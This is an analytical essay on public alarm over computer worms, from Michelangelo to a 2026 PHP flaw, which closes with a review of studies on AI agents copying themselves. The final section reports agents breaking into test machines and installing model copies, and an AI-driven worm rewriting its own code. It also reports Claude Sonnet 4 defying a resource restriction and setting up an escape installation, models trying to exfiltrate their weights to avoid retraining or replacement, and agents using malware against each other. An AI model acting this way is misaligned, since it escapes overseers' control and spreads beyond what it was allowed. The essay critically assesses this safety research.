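Slammer infected nearly every machine it could reach before the public had time to become alarmed. The most famous public scares were about threats with known dates, which newspapers could count down to. On 6 March 1992 the Michelangelo virus was due to erase data, and on 1 April 2009 the Conficker worm was due to start using a new method to receive instructions, but both days passed with little disruption.

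When a warning about a worm is followed by a quiet day, the threat may have been small, or people may have taken precautions that worked. In the second case, the precautions make the warning look false by preventing the harm, which is known as the preparedness paradox. This does happen, but anyone whose forecast fails can easily use it as an excuse.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at people who took no precautions. Suppose a virus is set to wipe 1,000 computers, and the owners of 900 clean them in time. If the other 100 lose their data, the warning was sound, but if most of them are unharmed, the threat was weak to begin with. The test doesn't work when a single measure protects everyone, as Marcus Hutchins's did against WannaCry, because there is no unprotected group to compare.

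### Michelangelo (1992)

The Michelangelo virus infected the part of a disk that a computer reads at startup, and it spread between PCs on floppy disks. If someone started an infected PC on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote data on the hard disk. An Australian antivirus expert discovered it in February 1991, according to Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus* (2012). It became news a year later, when established companies turned out to have shipped it by accident. *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992), a day-by-day log of the scare, lists up to 500 infected computers from Leading Edge and 839 infected software packages from Intel.

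Most of the frightening stories relied on one number. On 11 February Reuters reported that five million computers had the virus. Its source was John McAfee, who ran one of the leading antivirus companies. Smith explains in *The Little Virus That Didn't* that McAfee extrapolated from a study in which 15% of the computers at 600 sites had the virus. McAfee said afterwards that he had offered reporters a range of 50,000 to 5 million and told them to choose. Klaus Brunnstein, a virus expert at Hamburg University, suggested that a quarter of American PCs, or about 15 million, were infected. Charles Rutstein, a researcher at the National Computer Security Association, told reporters to expect no more than 10,000 worldwide.

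Rutstein was about right. Reporters looking for victims found only a few thousand, and that total included 2,400 computers at a New Jersey college where few machines had Michelangelo. AT&T lost data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. McAfee cut his own estimate to 10,000. He counted the victims who telephoned him and guessed that they were 5% of the total, which implies about 500 calls.

McAfee also said that precautions explained the low figure, and California's computer information manager agreed. Many people did take precautions. Symantec, another antivirus company, said that more than 250,000 users had obtained its free removal program, and Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later* mentions an IBM report that shops sold out of antivirus software. But to cut five million infections to 10,000, computer owners would have had to find and remove 499 of every 500 within a few weeks.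 Even if all 250,000 Symantec users had been infected, the program would have removed only 5% of the supposed total.

The reports received before the deadline don't fit five million infections either. In early March, when people worldwide were looking for Michelangelo, McAfee received about 120 reports a day. Trend Micro, which also sells antivirus software, says researchers later found other viruses far more often. Precautions saved some people's data, but the popular forecast was still hundreds of times too high.

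News coverage collapsed faster than the estimates did. Rosenberger logged nine newswire items on 3 March. The major newswires had stopped reporting on viruses by 6 a.m. on 7 March, and over the following week he found only a passing mention in a story about counterfeit software. No story appeared even on Friday 13 March, the trigger date of another well-known virus. These counts are only a rough guide, because Rosenberger was a critic of the scare and chose what to log. But they match the volatility that sociologists look for in a moral panic.

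The alarm also led to risky advice and misplaced blame. A newspaper columnist and a television science editor both advised people to leave their computers running from 5 to 7 March, because starting an infected computer on the 6th would trigger the Michelangelo virus. A power cut on the 6th would have restarted the machines and triggered it anyway. When an ordinary power failure shut down 1,200 cash machines in New York that day, customers blamed the virus.

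### The worst-case worm (2004)

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, two of the researchers who had analysed Slammer, warned about worms in a more disciplined way. They designed the most damaging plausible attack on the United States they could think of and estimated its cost. According to Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004), they wanted to judge how much society should invest in defence.

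Weaver and Paxson's imaginary worm attacked services that nearly every Windows computer used, especially file sharing, and carried a highly destructive payload. It might also detect that it was on a laptop and leave the machine working until the owner carried it behind a company's firewall (Bradner 2004). The worm could infect as many as 50 million computers before antivirus companies could react. Weaver and Paxson estimated the damage at about $50 billion to just over $100 billion, even though they counted damage to home PCs as zero. The lower figure is about $1,000 per infected machine.

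Stuart Staniford, their co-author on the earlier paper about worms that spread in minutes, thought the damage could be substantially larger. Network engineers were more skeptical. In *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, Donelan (2004) pointed out that some people already rebuilt their Windows computers several times a year, and asked whether a worm that forced them to do it again would add much to the cost. Donelan was joking, but had a fair point about counting every repair as a loss. The joke leaves out the effect of everyone having to rebuild at once, which is what stopped the gates at Maersk's terminals in 2017.

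No such worm has appeared, and Weaver and Paxson did not estimate how likely one was. At their lower damage figure, the expected harm would be $500 million a year if the annual chance were 1%, and $5 million if it were 1 in 10,000.

Worms have done far less damage than in Weaver and Paxson's scenario, probably partly because defences improved and partly because few attackers have wanted to destroy computers indiscriminately. Weaver and Paxson recommended restricting file sharing on desktop computers, among other measures. In August 2004, Microsoft switched on the Windows firewall by default, which closed many home and office machines to this kind of attack. WannaCry and NotPetya still spread through Windows file sharing 13 years later, but WannaCry hit about 200,000 computers, or 0.4% of the 50 million in the scenario. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at $10 billion worldwide,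 a fifth of Weaver and Paxson's lower figure for the United States alone.

### Conficker (2009)

Conficker was a much more serious infection than Michelangelo. It appeared in late 2008, used a flaw Microsoft had patched that October, and spread to millions of Windows computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* notes that it also turned off Windows updates and antivirus protection. This left infected machines open to other malicious software. The victims included the French navy and hospitals in Sheffield.

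Researchers worried most about how Conficker received instructions. Every day, each infected machine calculated a new list of 250 web addresses and checked them for commands. The worm's author knew the list in advance and could take control of the whole botnet by registering just one address. Researchers also worked out how the list was calculated, so companies, universities and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block every address before the author could use it.

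The author replied with a new version that would draw on a longer list of 50,000 addresses a day, starting on 1 April 2009. The code scheduled nothing else for that date, but nobody outside knew what orders, if any, would follow. CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on the worm three days beforehand, and much of the press treated the date as a deadline for disaster.

No attack came on 1 April, but soon afterwards another version, Conficker.E, reached machines that were already infected. It brought a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus product that frightened users into paying for protection. According to *Conficker Summary and Review*, a report by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, Conficker.E removed itself on 3 May but left behind a peer-to-peer network, through which infected machines can pass files directly to each other. Whoever controlled Conficker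 had therefore found a way around the blocked addresses and used it for petty fraud.

In its own 2011 account, the working group said its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the botnet. iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the group's biggest failure was that it could not clean the infected computers. The claim of success needs some qualification, since Conficker.E got through and the evidence comes mainly from people who took part. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, relied on interviews in which nearly everyone called the blocking successful.

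The preparedness paradox is hardest to test with Conficker, because blocking an address protects every infected machine at once. The blocking must have made it harder to command millions of computers together. But the worm's author had another working channel and did nothing dramatic with it, which suggests that a modest criminal aim also limited the harm. Both explanations can be true, and there isn't enough surviving evidence to tell how much each contributed.

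The alarm about the Conficker worm was wrong about the date but roughly right about the size of the infection. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions of machines were still infected almost two years later.

### The PHP emergency (2026)

In October 2026 the alarm was about two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind an estimated 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, to read a server's memory or take over the server without a password. People feared that attackers might do this on a huge scale, with or without a worm. The security company Calif had found the flaws in August with the help of an OpenAI model, and the Google-owned company Wiz found them independently a few weeks later.

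PHP's developers had planned to announce the flaws and the fix together, but word got out on 20 October, the day before the fix, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch at once or disconnect vulnerable systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The Paris police, the Dutch digital identity service and the Wikimedia Foundation took sites or systems offline, and Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its advice. In Formosa Deportiva's *Flaw in PHP computer language leads to shutdown of websites around world*, Costin Raiu, co-founder of a security company, said the next step was "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server".

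Successful attacks were slower to appear. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 October German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none, and that Germany's cybersecurity agency called the flaws harder to exploit than expected. By 26 October Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded attackers gaining control of his decoy servers 35 times, though he had set the servers up to make the attack easy. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation. It also reported that the security firm Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim to have traced a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws.

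Soon afterwards, the security company Dream found that Chinese attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take over 25 servers, starting on 23 October. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) identifies the targets as Palo Alto firewalls running outdated software, some of which reportedly belonged to organisations linked to the US government. The attackers tunnelled from one of these into the internal network within hours. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

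The number of attempted attacks was a poor measure of the danger. Cloudflare counted millions. But Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that when the network company examined about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, about a third carried labels describing them as defensive checks. Webglobe, a Czech web host, also received thousands of suspicious requests. Its technology chief says in Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* that the company could have boasted of repelling thousands of attacks, but that this would have been untrue because most were scans.

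PHP is the best test of the preparedness paradox, because several companies measured who had taken precautions. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* followed 87,865 websites that did not yet show the fix on 22 October:

| Who installs the update | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting company, for its customers | 96% | 96% |
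| The owner of a cloud server | 13% | 23% |
| All sites in the study | – | 49% |

In a larger population, the security company Censys found 32.5 million PHP services still reporting vulnerable versions after a week. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that in mid-November Censys counted more than half of over 50 million exposed servers as unpatched. If patching had been the main thing preventing mass compromise, attackers should have broken into a large share of those machines, but known break-ins numbered in the dozens.

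The better explanation is that the attack is difficult. It depends on how a particular build of PHP arranges its memory, and a wrong guess usually just crashes the process. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that many of the attack programs circulating online came from people who had asked an AI model for one and lacked the expertise to make it work.

This verdict is uncertain for several reasons. Some servers that look vulnerable are not, because suppliers can install the fix without changing the version number, and firewalls can protect others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* argues that attackers may have stolen passwords from a server's memory without leaving a trace, so nobody can prove that an exposed server lost nothing. The security company Trail of Bits said it had a private attack program that worked against standard configurations.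 Mass compromise was therefore a real possibility, and may only have needed more time or skill than the first wave of attackers had.

The official advice looks more reasonable than the forecasts. On 21 October nobody could know how difficult the attack would be, a fix was free, and most sites could survive a few hours offline. Losing control of a server is so much worse than closing a website for an afternoon that the precaution made sense even if an attack was fairly unlikely. Raiu had predicted what would happen next, which is a much stronger claim than saying an attack was worth guarding against. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described the attack as already ravaging servers. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

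### The outbreaks nobody counted down to

Unlike these scares, the most harmful outbreaks came with little or no public warning. The Morris worm, Slammer, Mirai and NotPetya surprised nearly everyone except a few specialists. Michelangelo led the news for a week but did far less harm than NotPetya, which newspapers had not warned about.

Specialists often judged the danger better than the public did. Before the Slammer and WannaCry outbreaks, they knew about the flaws those worms would exploit and knew that very fast worms were possible. But they did not predict when an attack would come, and few people outside the profession paid attention to their warnings.

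A threat with a known trigger date is easier to report, and people have time to prepare for it. This biases any comparison between alarm and harm, because the threats that attract the most coverage are often ones that defenders have already analyzed. Researchers knew when the Michelangelo virus would strike only because they had a copy of it, since an attacker who wants to cause damage has no reason to announce the date.

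Four cases are too few to calculate how often public alarm is right. Michelangelo did far less damage than predicted, but that is not a good reason to dismiss a new warning, because NotPetya did severe damage. Nor is the volume of coverage evidence of danger, since the most heavily covered of the four scares concerned one of the least harmful programs.

### Who gained from the alarm

Many reports of McAfee's estimate left out, or mentioned only in passing, that his company had sold more than 7 million copies of its virus scanner and expected revenues above $20 million in 1992. He denied hyping the threat and said the scare had cost him money, because his software was shareware and many of the callers had never paid for it. A product manager at a rival company, Central Point Software, repeated the figure of five million. Martin Tibor, a data-recovery consultant who had telephoned reporters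 about the virus, admitted that he was partly looking for business, and he gained one client.

Commercial interest did not reliably predict who exaggerated, however. Peter Tippett, who ran an antivirus company, told the Associated Press that people were more likely to spill coffee on their keyboards than to catch Michelangelo. Ross Greenberg, who wrote a competing antivirus program, thought the press was not interested in his simple advice to make a backup and run one repair command. In 2026, too, people who sell security services were among the first to call the PHP threat overblown. A seller's interest is a good reason to ask for the data behind a number, and the data would not have supported McAfee's number.

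The PHP scare was also good publicity for AI, and for OpenAI's models in particular. OpenAI had paid for the audit that found the flaws, and it said, correctly, that the discovery marked "a new phase" in which AI can find bugs of internet-wide importance.

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute in Virginia, argued that American officials, contractors and politicians were inflating cyber threats. They compared warnings of digital catastrophe to claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, because in both cases the public had to trust evidence it could not see. They warned that a "cyber-industrial complex" would grow around the resulting budgets, and wanted the government to release its evidence before Congress regulated cybersecurity.

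Brito and Watkins are right to demand evidence that outsiders can check, and such a check would have exposed the five million figure in a day. Their argument works less well as a general explanation of alarm. Agencies do gain from a threat that justifies spending, but they also expect more blame for a missed disaster than for a false alarm, so even an honest official with no budget to defend will tend to over-warn. Brito and Watkins also wrote before WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread with the help of a tool from one of the agencies they were criticising.

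### Viruses, AIDS and "safe computing"

Other scholars asked why computer viruses frightened people so much. The cultural critic Andrew Ross argued in *Hacking Away at the Counterculture* (1990) that reporting on viruses had borrowed the language of the AIDS crisis, with its killer infections and suspicion of intimate contact. He thought the scare taught people to distrust software from friends, which suited companies that wanted customers to buy programs instead of copying them. The sociologist Deborah Lupton developed the comparison in *Panic Computing* (1994). She thought the metaphor reflected unease about people's growing dependence on computers, and that it portrayed the owner of an infected machine as careless or promiscuous.

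The Michelangelo coverage fits their argument well. In a story of 3 March 1992 that many television presenters read out word for word, the Associated Press asked people whether they knew where their floppy disks had been and recommended "safe computing", an allusion to safe-sex manuals. Newswires also repeatedly and wrongly claimed that Michelangelo spread through computer bulletin boards, where hobbyists exchanged programs. Some of the best-documented infections came in new products from respectable manufacturers, so the moral lesson about sharing drew attention away from one of the actual sources.

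Programs that copy themselves began as experiments, like the worms at Xerox. In *Digital Contagions* (2007), the media theorist Jussi Parikka traced how the security industry and the press came to portray them as an enemy invading from outside. He saw them instead as a product of the same copying and connecting that makes networks useful.

These studies explain the tone of the alarm better than they measure its accuracy. A biological metaphor can be both frightening and apt. The epidemic model fit Code Red, and the advice to limit contact between machines is often correct. Judging whether people feared Michelangelo too much still required counting the computers it damaged.

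### The security researchers' reply

Rutstein, who had called Michelangelo overhyped "without question", also defended the hype. He wrote to a McAfee employee that it was justified if it had saved one critical machine at a hospital. John Schneidawind, who covered the story for *USA Today*, said he would rather err on the side of caution. McAfee argued that the numbers mattered less than the fact that large companies had shipped a destructive virus to their customers, a real failure that the press had largely ignored.

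Researchers made this case more carefully in 2026. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs distinguished among attacks that are attempted, attacks that work on a particular server, and attacks that succeed across the internet. He said PHP2Shell had not become the catastrophe people feared, but that everyone should still patch immediately. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the Australian researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pointed out that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later.

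Calderone's position is stronger than Rutstein's because it doesn't depend on the exaggeration. Saving one hospital computer would justify telling hospitals to check their disks, but not telling them that five million machines were about to fail. A false number makes people less likely to trust the next warning. Smith feared that reporters who felt cheated by Michelangelo would ignore more destructive viruses later.

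Alarm also prompts less action than its defenders assume. Even during the PHP emergency, when governments were issuing warnings and famous websites were offline, updates surged for only two days and then dropped sharply, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). That same week, IPinfo tracked 643 American university web addresses, most of which used a security certificate that Google's Chrome browser was about to stop trusting. Few people outside the universities heard about the change, but the share using the old certificate fell from 88% to 9% in seven days because visitors would otherwise have seen an error page.

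## Can AI systems copy themselves from machine to machine?

In the PHP emergency, AI models helped people find a way into other computers. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether an AI agent can leave a working copy of itself on another machine. By 2026, some agents could break into machines that the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable and leave working copies of themselves there.

### Early tests (2023–2025)

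METR ran the first well-known tests in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It gave AI agents tasks that a system would need to master to survive on its own, such as obtaining resources and copying itself. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agents could carry out simple but risky operations and outline plausible plans for harder ones, but struggled with anything that took many steps.

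In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that divides self-replication into parts. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues used it to test whether models could obtain resources, extract a model's weights from the system holding them, set up a copy on new hardware, and keep that copy running for a long time. They found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly. UK AISI reported that the models were good at dealing with cloud computing providers and worse at setting up copies and keeping access to them.

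Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, had a better than even chance of success on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when allowed ten attempts. This result sounds stronger than it is, because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. To replicate, an agent also has to complete every stage in sequence, and UK AISI warned that passing all the tasks separately would not prove that a model could do that.

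In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence in an easier form by telling agents based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models to copy themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine. In one scenario the agent had to copy itself if it detected that it was about to be shut down, and in another it had to make a copy that would make further copies. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the agents looked for a workaround, sometimes by restarting the system. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since five successes could easily come from an agent with a true success rate of 30% or 70%.

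According to *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the Fudan team reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. One mid-sized Qwen model succeeded in 70% of trials.

The main objection to the Fudan studies is that copying files on request is an ordinary programming task. The agents copied some files, started a program, checked that it responded and fixed any errors. They were following instructions, and they didn't have to break in because they already had access to the destination. All of this is true, and it makes the talk of a crossed "red line" in the first study's title look overblown. But the agents also worked out how to handle errors that nobody had prepared them for, which an ordinary worm cannot do.

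Raizada and colleagues set even easier tasks, from copying a file within a folder to placing a copy in a neighbouring virtual environment. Eight models tried each of the five tasks once and passed 26 of the 40 attempts. None of the tasks required breaking into anything or moving a set of weights. The overall score depends heavily on speed and economy, so the ranking is a poor guide to which models could spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and came last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and tied for first place.

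Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded this early research in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the March 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot, and called the overall case "speculative" because the two conflict. The conflict is smaller than it looks because RepliBench included obtaining resources and extracting weights, which the Fudan agents did not have to do, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other. Uuk and colleagues also stopped looking for studies in August 2025, before the strongest experiments.

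### Breaking in and copying (May 2026)

Air and colleagues at the Californian research group Palisade combined the break-in and the copying in one test. The target was a simulated machine running a small website with one planted flaw, through which an attacker could get the login details for the whole machine. The researchers told an AI agent to take full control of the target and set up a working AI model there. They named the target but did not tell the agent what the flaw was. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered a query.

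The agents used both closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The main results leave out runs in which the agent refused the task:

| Model | Runs | Took full control of target | Left a working model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
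| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% happened between models released nine months apart. Opus 4 already took control of the target in every run, so the targets were too easy to show whether Claude got better at hacking. Opus 4's failures came later, mostly while moving the weights or getting the copied model to run, and Opus 4.6 rarely failed at either.

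The Claude and GPT agents did not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them Qwen's weights to install. The Qwen agents did copy their own weights, but less reliably. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website, where they were already available, instead of copying them from the machine it was on.

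Counting refusals as failures lowers some of the success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it left a working model in only 15% of all its runs, and Qwen3.5-122B left one in 7%. The rate for Opus 4.6 falls only from 81% to 73%. It is reasonable to leave refusals out when estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, since the Qwen models often agreed once the researchers described the task as a security contest or a safety test.

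In the most striking run, an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B started in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking in through a different kind of flaw each time. It had no human help after the first prompt and made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. They had arranged for each copy to find its next target at a fixed address. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the same model's ordinary runs, only about 1 attempt in 27 would produce three copies in a row.

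Palisade also built a simulator that extrapolates from the measured speeds and success rates. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in one simulation Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling the number about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so it omits the shortage of clean machines that slows any worm in the epidemic model. It also appears to assume that every copy would be as capable as Opus, although in the experiment Opus made copies of Qwen. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

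Jamieson O'Reilly, who had urged caution about the PHP flaws, thought this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server. But he told *The Guardian* that such test environments were like "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely agree about the limits, noting that their targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection and that real websites rarely expose login details in this way. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which the experiment did not test.

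### A worm that chooses its own attacks (June 2026)

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, tested something closer to a traditional worm. They built a simulated company network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and smart devices. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, such as the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited through EternalBlue. The worm started from a single machine with no information about the network, and had to work out an attack for each machine. It used an unmodified open-weight model that fits on one data-centre processor.

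The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human help. On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a new copy of its agent on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of the 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% is a share of only the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified. The paper's other headline figure is correct, since 20.4 copies amount to 61.8% of the network.

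Only 44% of attempts to take control succeeded. The rest usually failed because of faulty code, even though the agent had chosen a suitable approach. But when one copy of the worm failed against a machine, others could try again, and the copies shared any passwords they found.

The worm was extremely slow compared with earlier ones. It took days to reach 20 machines, while Slammer infected most of its victims within minutes. The new worm's numbers also grew roughly linearly at first, instead of doubling at regular intervals.

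Its advantage was that it could exploit different flaws. On three additional machines, the researchers planted flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Using published information about those flaws, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching a single flaw, which was enough to stop Slammer, would not have stopped the Toronto worm if the same machine had another.

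The experiment is weaker evidence of what a model could do alone, because people had built much of the worm around it. The agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself, so the researchers gave it special tools for copying. With those tools, it started a new copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to be able to run the language model, and copies on the others had to send their questions elsewhere.

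In the main runs, the researchers supplied a shared pool of processors to answer all those questions, so the worm spread its agent software without setting up the language model on stolen hardware. In a separate test, it set up the model and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured speed may be optimistic because the seven-day runs did not include this setup.

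Several times, the worm rewrote parts of its own code after an attack or copying attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers had placed their containment measures outside the simulated machines, where the worm could not alter them. They also checked infections independently, because a program that can change its own code can produce misleading logs.

The network had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and nobody trying to stop the attack. Guan and colleagues say their results do not show whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many secure ones. They also withheld parts of the design to avoid helping criminals. That was responsible, but other researchers cannot fully check the work until they get access to the code, which the university plans to offer to people it has vetted.

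### Smaller models on cheaper devices (October 2026)

The Palisade and Toronto agents both depended on expensive processors. In October 2026 William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic examined whether small models could spread among cheap household devices instead. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes three experiments:

- A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) managed to get an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
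- The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 20 minutes.
- On a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle.

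Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models might be able to replicate on such devices within months. By their own rough estimate, a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that small models could already perform the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. Anthropic also expected such systems to spread slowly.

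Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had set them up to succeed. He was right about the hacking, because the imitation devices had a connection that required no login. He also had a point about self-replication, since the model directing the process ran on a separate server and the devices were too small to hold it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed both facts and described their result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The complaint about agency matters less, because an attacker could supply the goal. The experiments do not prove the central step in the forecast, in which a small model runs on household devices and spreads from them by itself.

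### Do AI agents copy themselves unasked?

In all these experiments, people told the agents to copy something or built them to spread. To study agents' own tendency to replicate, Zhang and colleagues gave them ordinary operational jobs and never mentioned replication. Each agent ran an online service on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a group of machines. The researchers tested 21 versions of AI models, including three models both with and without extended reasoning. Each version had ten trials in each scenario.

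In one scenario the service was overloaded, and the agent had to take "appropriate measures" to restore it. The expected solution was to start more copies of the service, and three were enough, so the researchers measured how often an agent started too many. Agents based on Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both solved the problem every time, but the Qwen agent made too many copies in all ten trials and the Claude agent never did. A test that recorded only whether an agent could copy itself would not have shown this difference.

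In the other scenario, the agent was told to keep the service continuously available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it to save resources. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained under heavy load, made too many copies in nine of ten trials. In four trials it set up a separate installation that the shutdown process did not affect, which the researchers called an escape.

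Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. In the overload scenario, 14 of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half their trials. In the shutdown scenario, the numbers were 11 and eight. The agents also had a job that called for extra copies, and in the shutdown scenario their instructions practically required them to resist the process that was removing them. Making ten copies of a service when three would do is a fault that could be expensive and disruptive, but it is weak evidence that an agent wants to survive.

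A further test barred agents from using the cluster's resources. The paper says the Claude models complied perfectly and stopped copying. Its figures show this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they also show that Claude Sonnet 4 kept making copies in every trial. Ignoring an explicit restriction is more worrying than making too many copies, so this result deserved more attention than it got.

Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise what happened when they added a threat to shut down any agent that failed. OpenAI's o4-mini had made copies in two of ten trials under the restriction, and with the threat it did so in three. They describe this as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake. A difference of one trial could easily be chance, although o4-mini also made too many copies in two of the trials with the threat and in none without it.

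The definition of a copy also differed between models. Agents based on open-weight models had to copy their weights, but those based on closed models copied only their software and settings, while the model stayed on its developer's servers. The developer could have disabled all those closed-model copies at once by cutting off access. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, where the researchers work, has since added a similar shutdown scenario to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

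Other experiments have produced more deliberate attempts to escape. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study that trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Another study from that year found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced. These results show that a model can try to copy itself without a direct order, but they depend on situations that researchers designed to provoke this behavior.

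Anthropic has found that agents may also use self-replicating programs when their goals conflict. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to move shared software to a different programming language. Their objectives clashed, and they used self-replicating malware against one another. This is closer to an agent releasing a worm than to an agent copying itself, but it means that a worm may not always need a person with bad intentions to release it.

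Air and colleagues report that success rates on UK AISI's replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but that the institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. Over roughly the same period, two leading companies gave the ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

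### Which fear each study bears on

The Toronto study is the strongest evidence for the fear that people will release AI-driven worms. It shows that a capable team can build one around a model anyone can download. The Palisade study supports the same fear, because its Qwen agents broke into machines and copied themselves when told to. Anthropic's work on household devices suggests that the hardware a worm needs may become cheaper, but it is much weaker evidence that a worm could use that hardware now. METR's early tests, RepliBench, SOCK and the Fudan studies mainly show how the underlying skills developed, and newer results have superseded their conclusions about what models cannot do.

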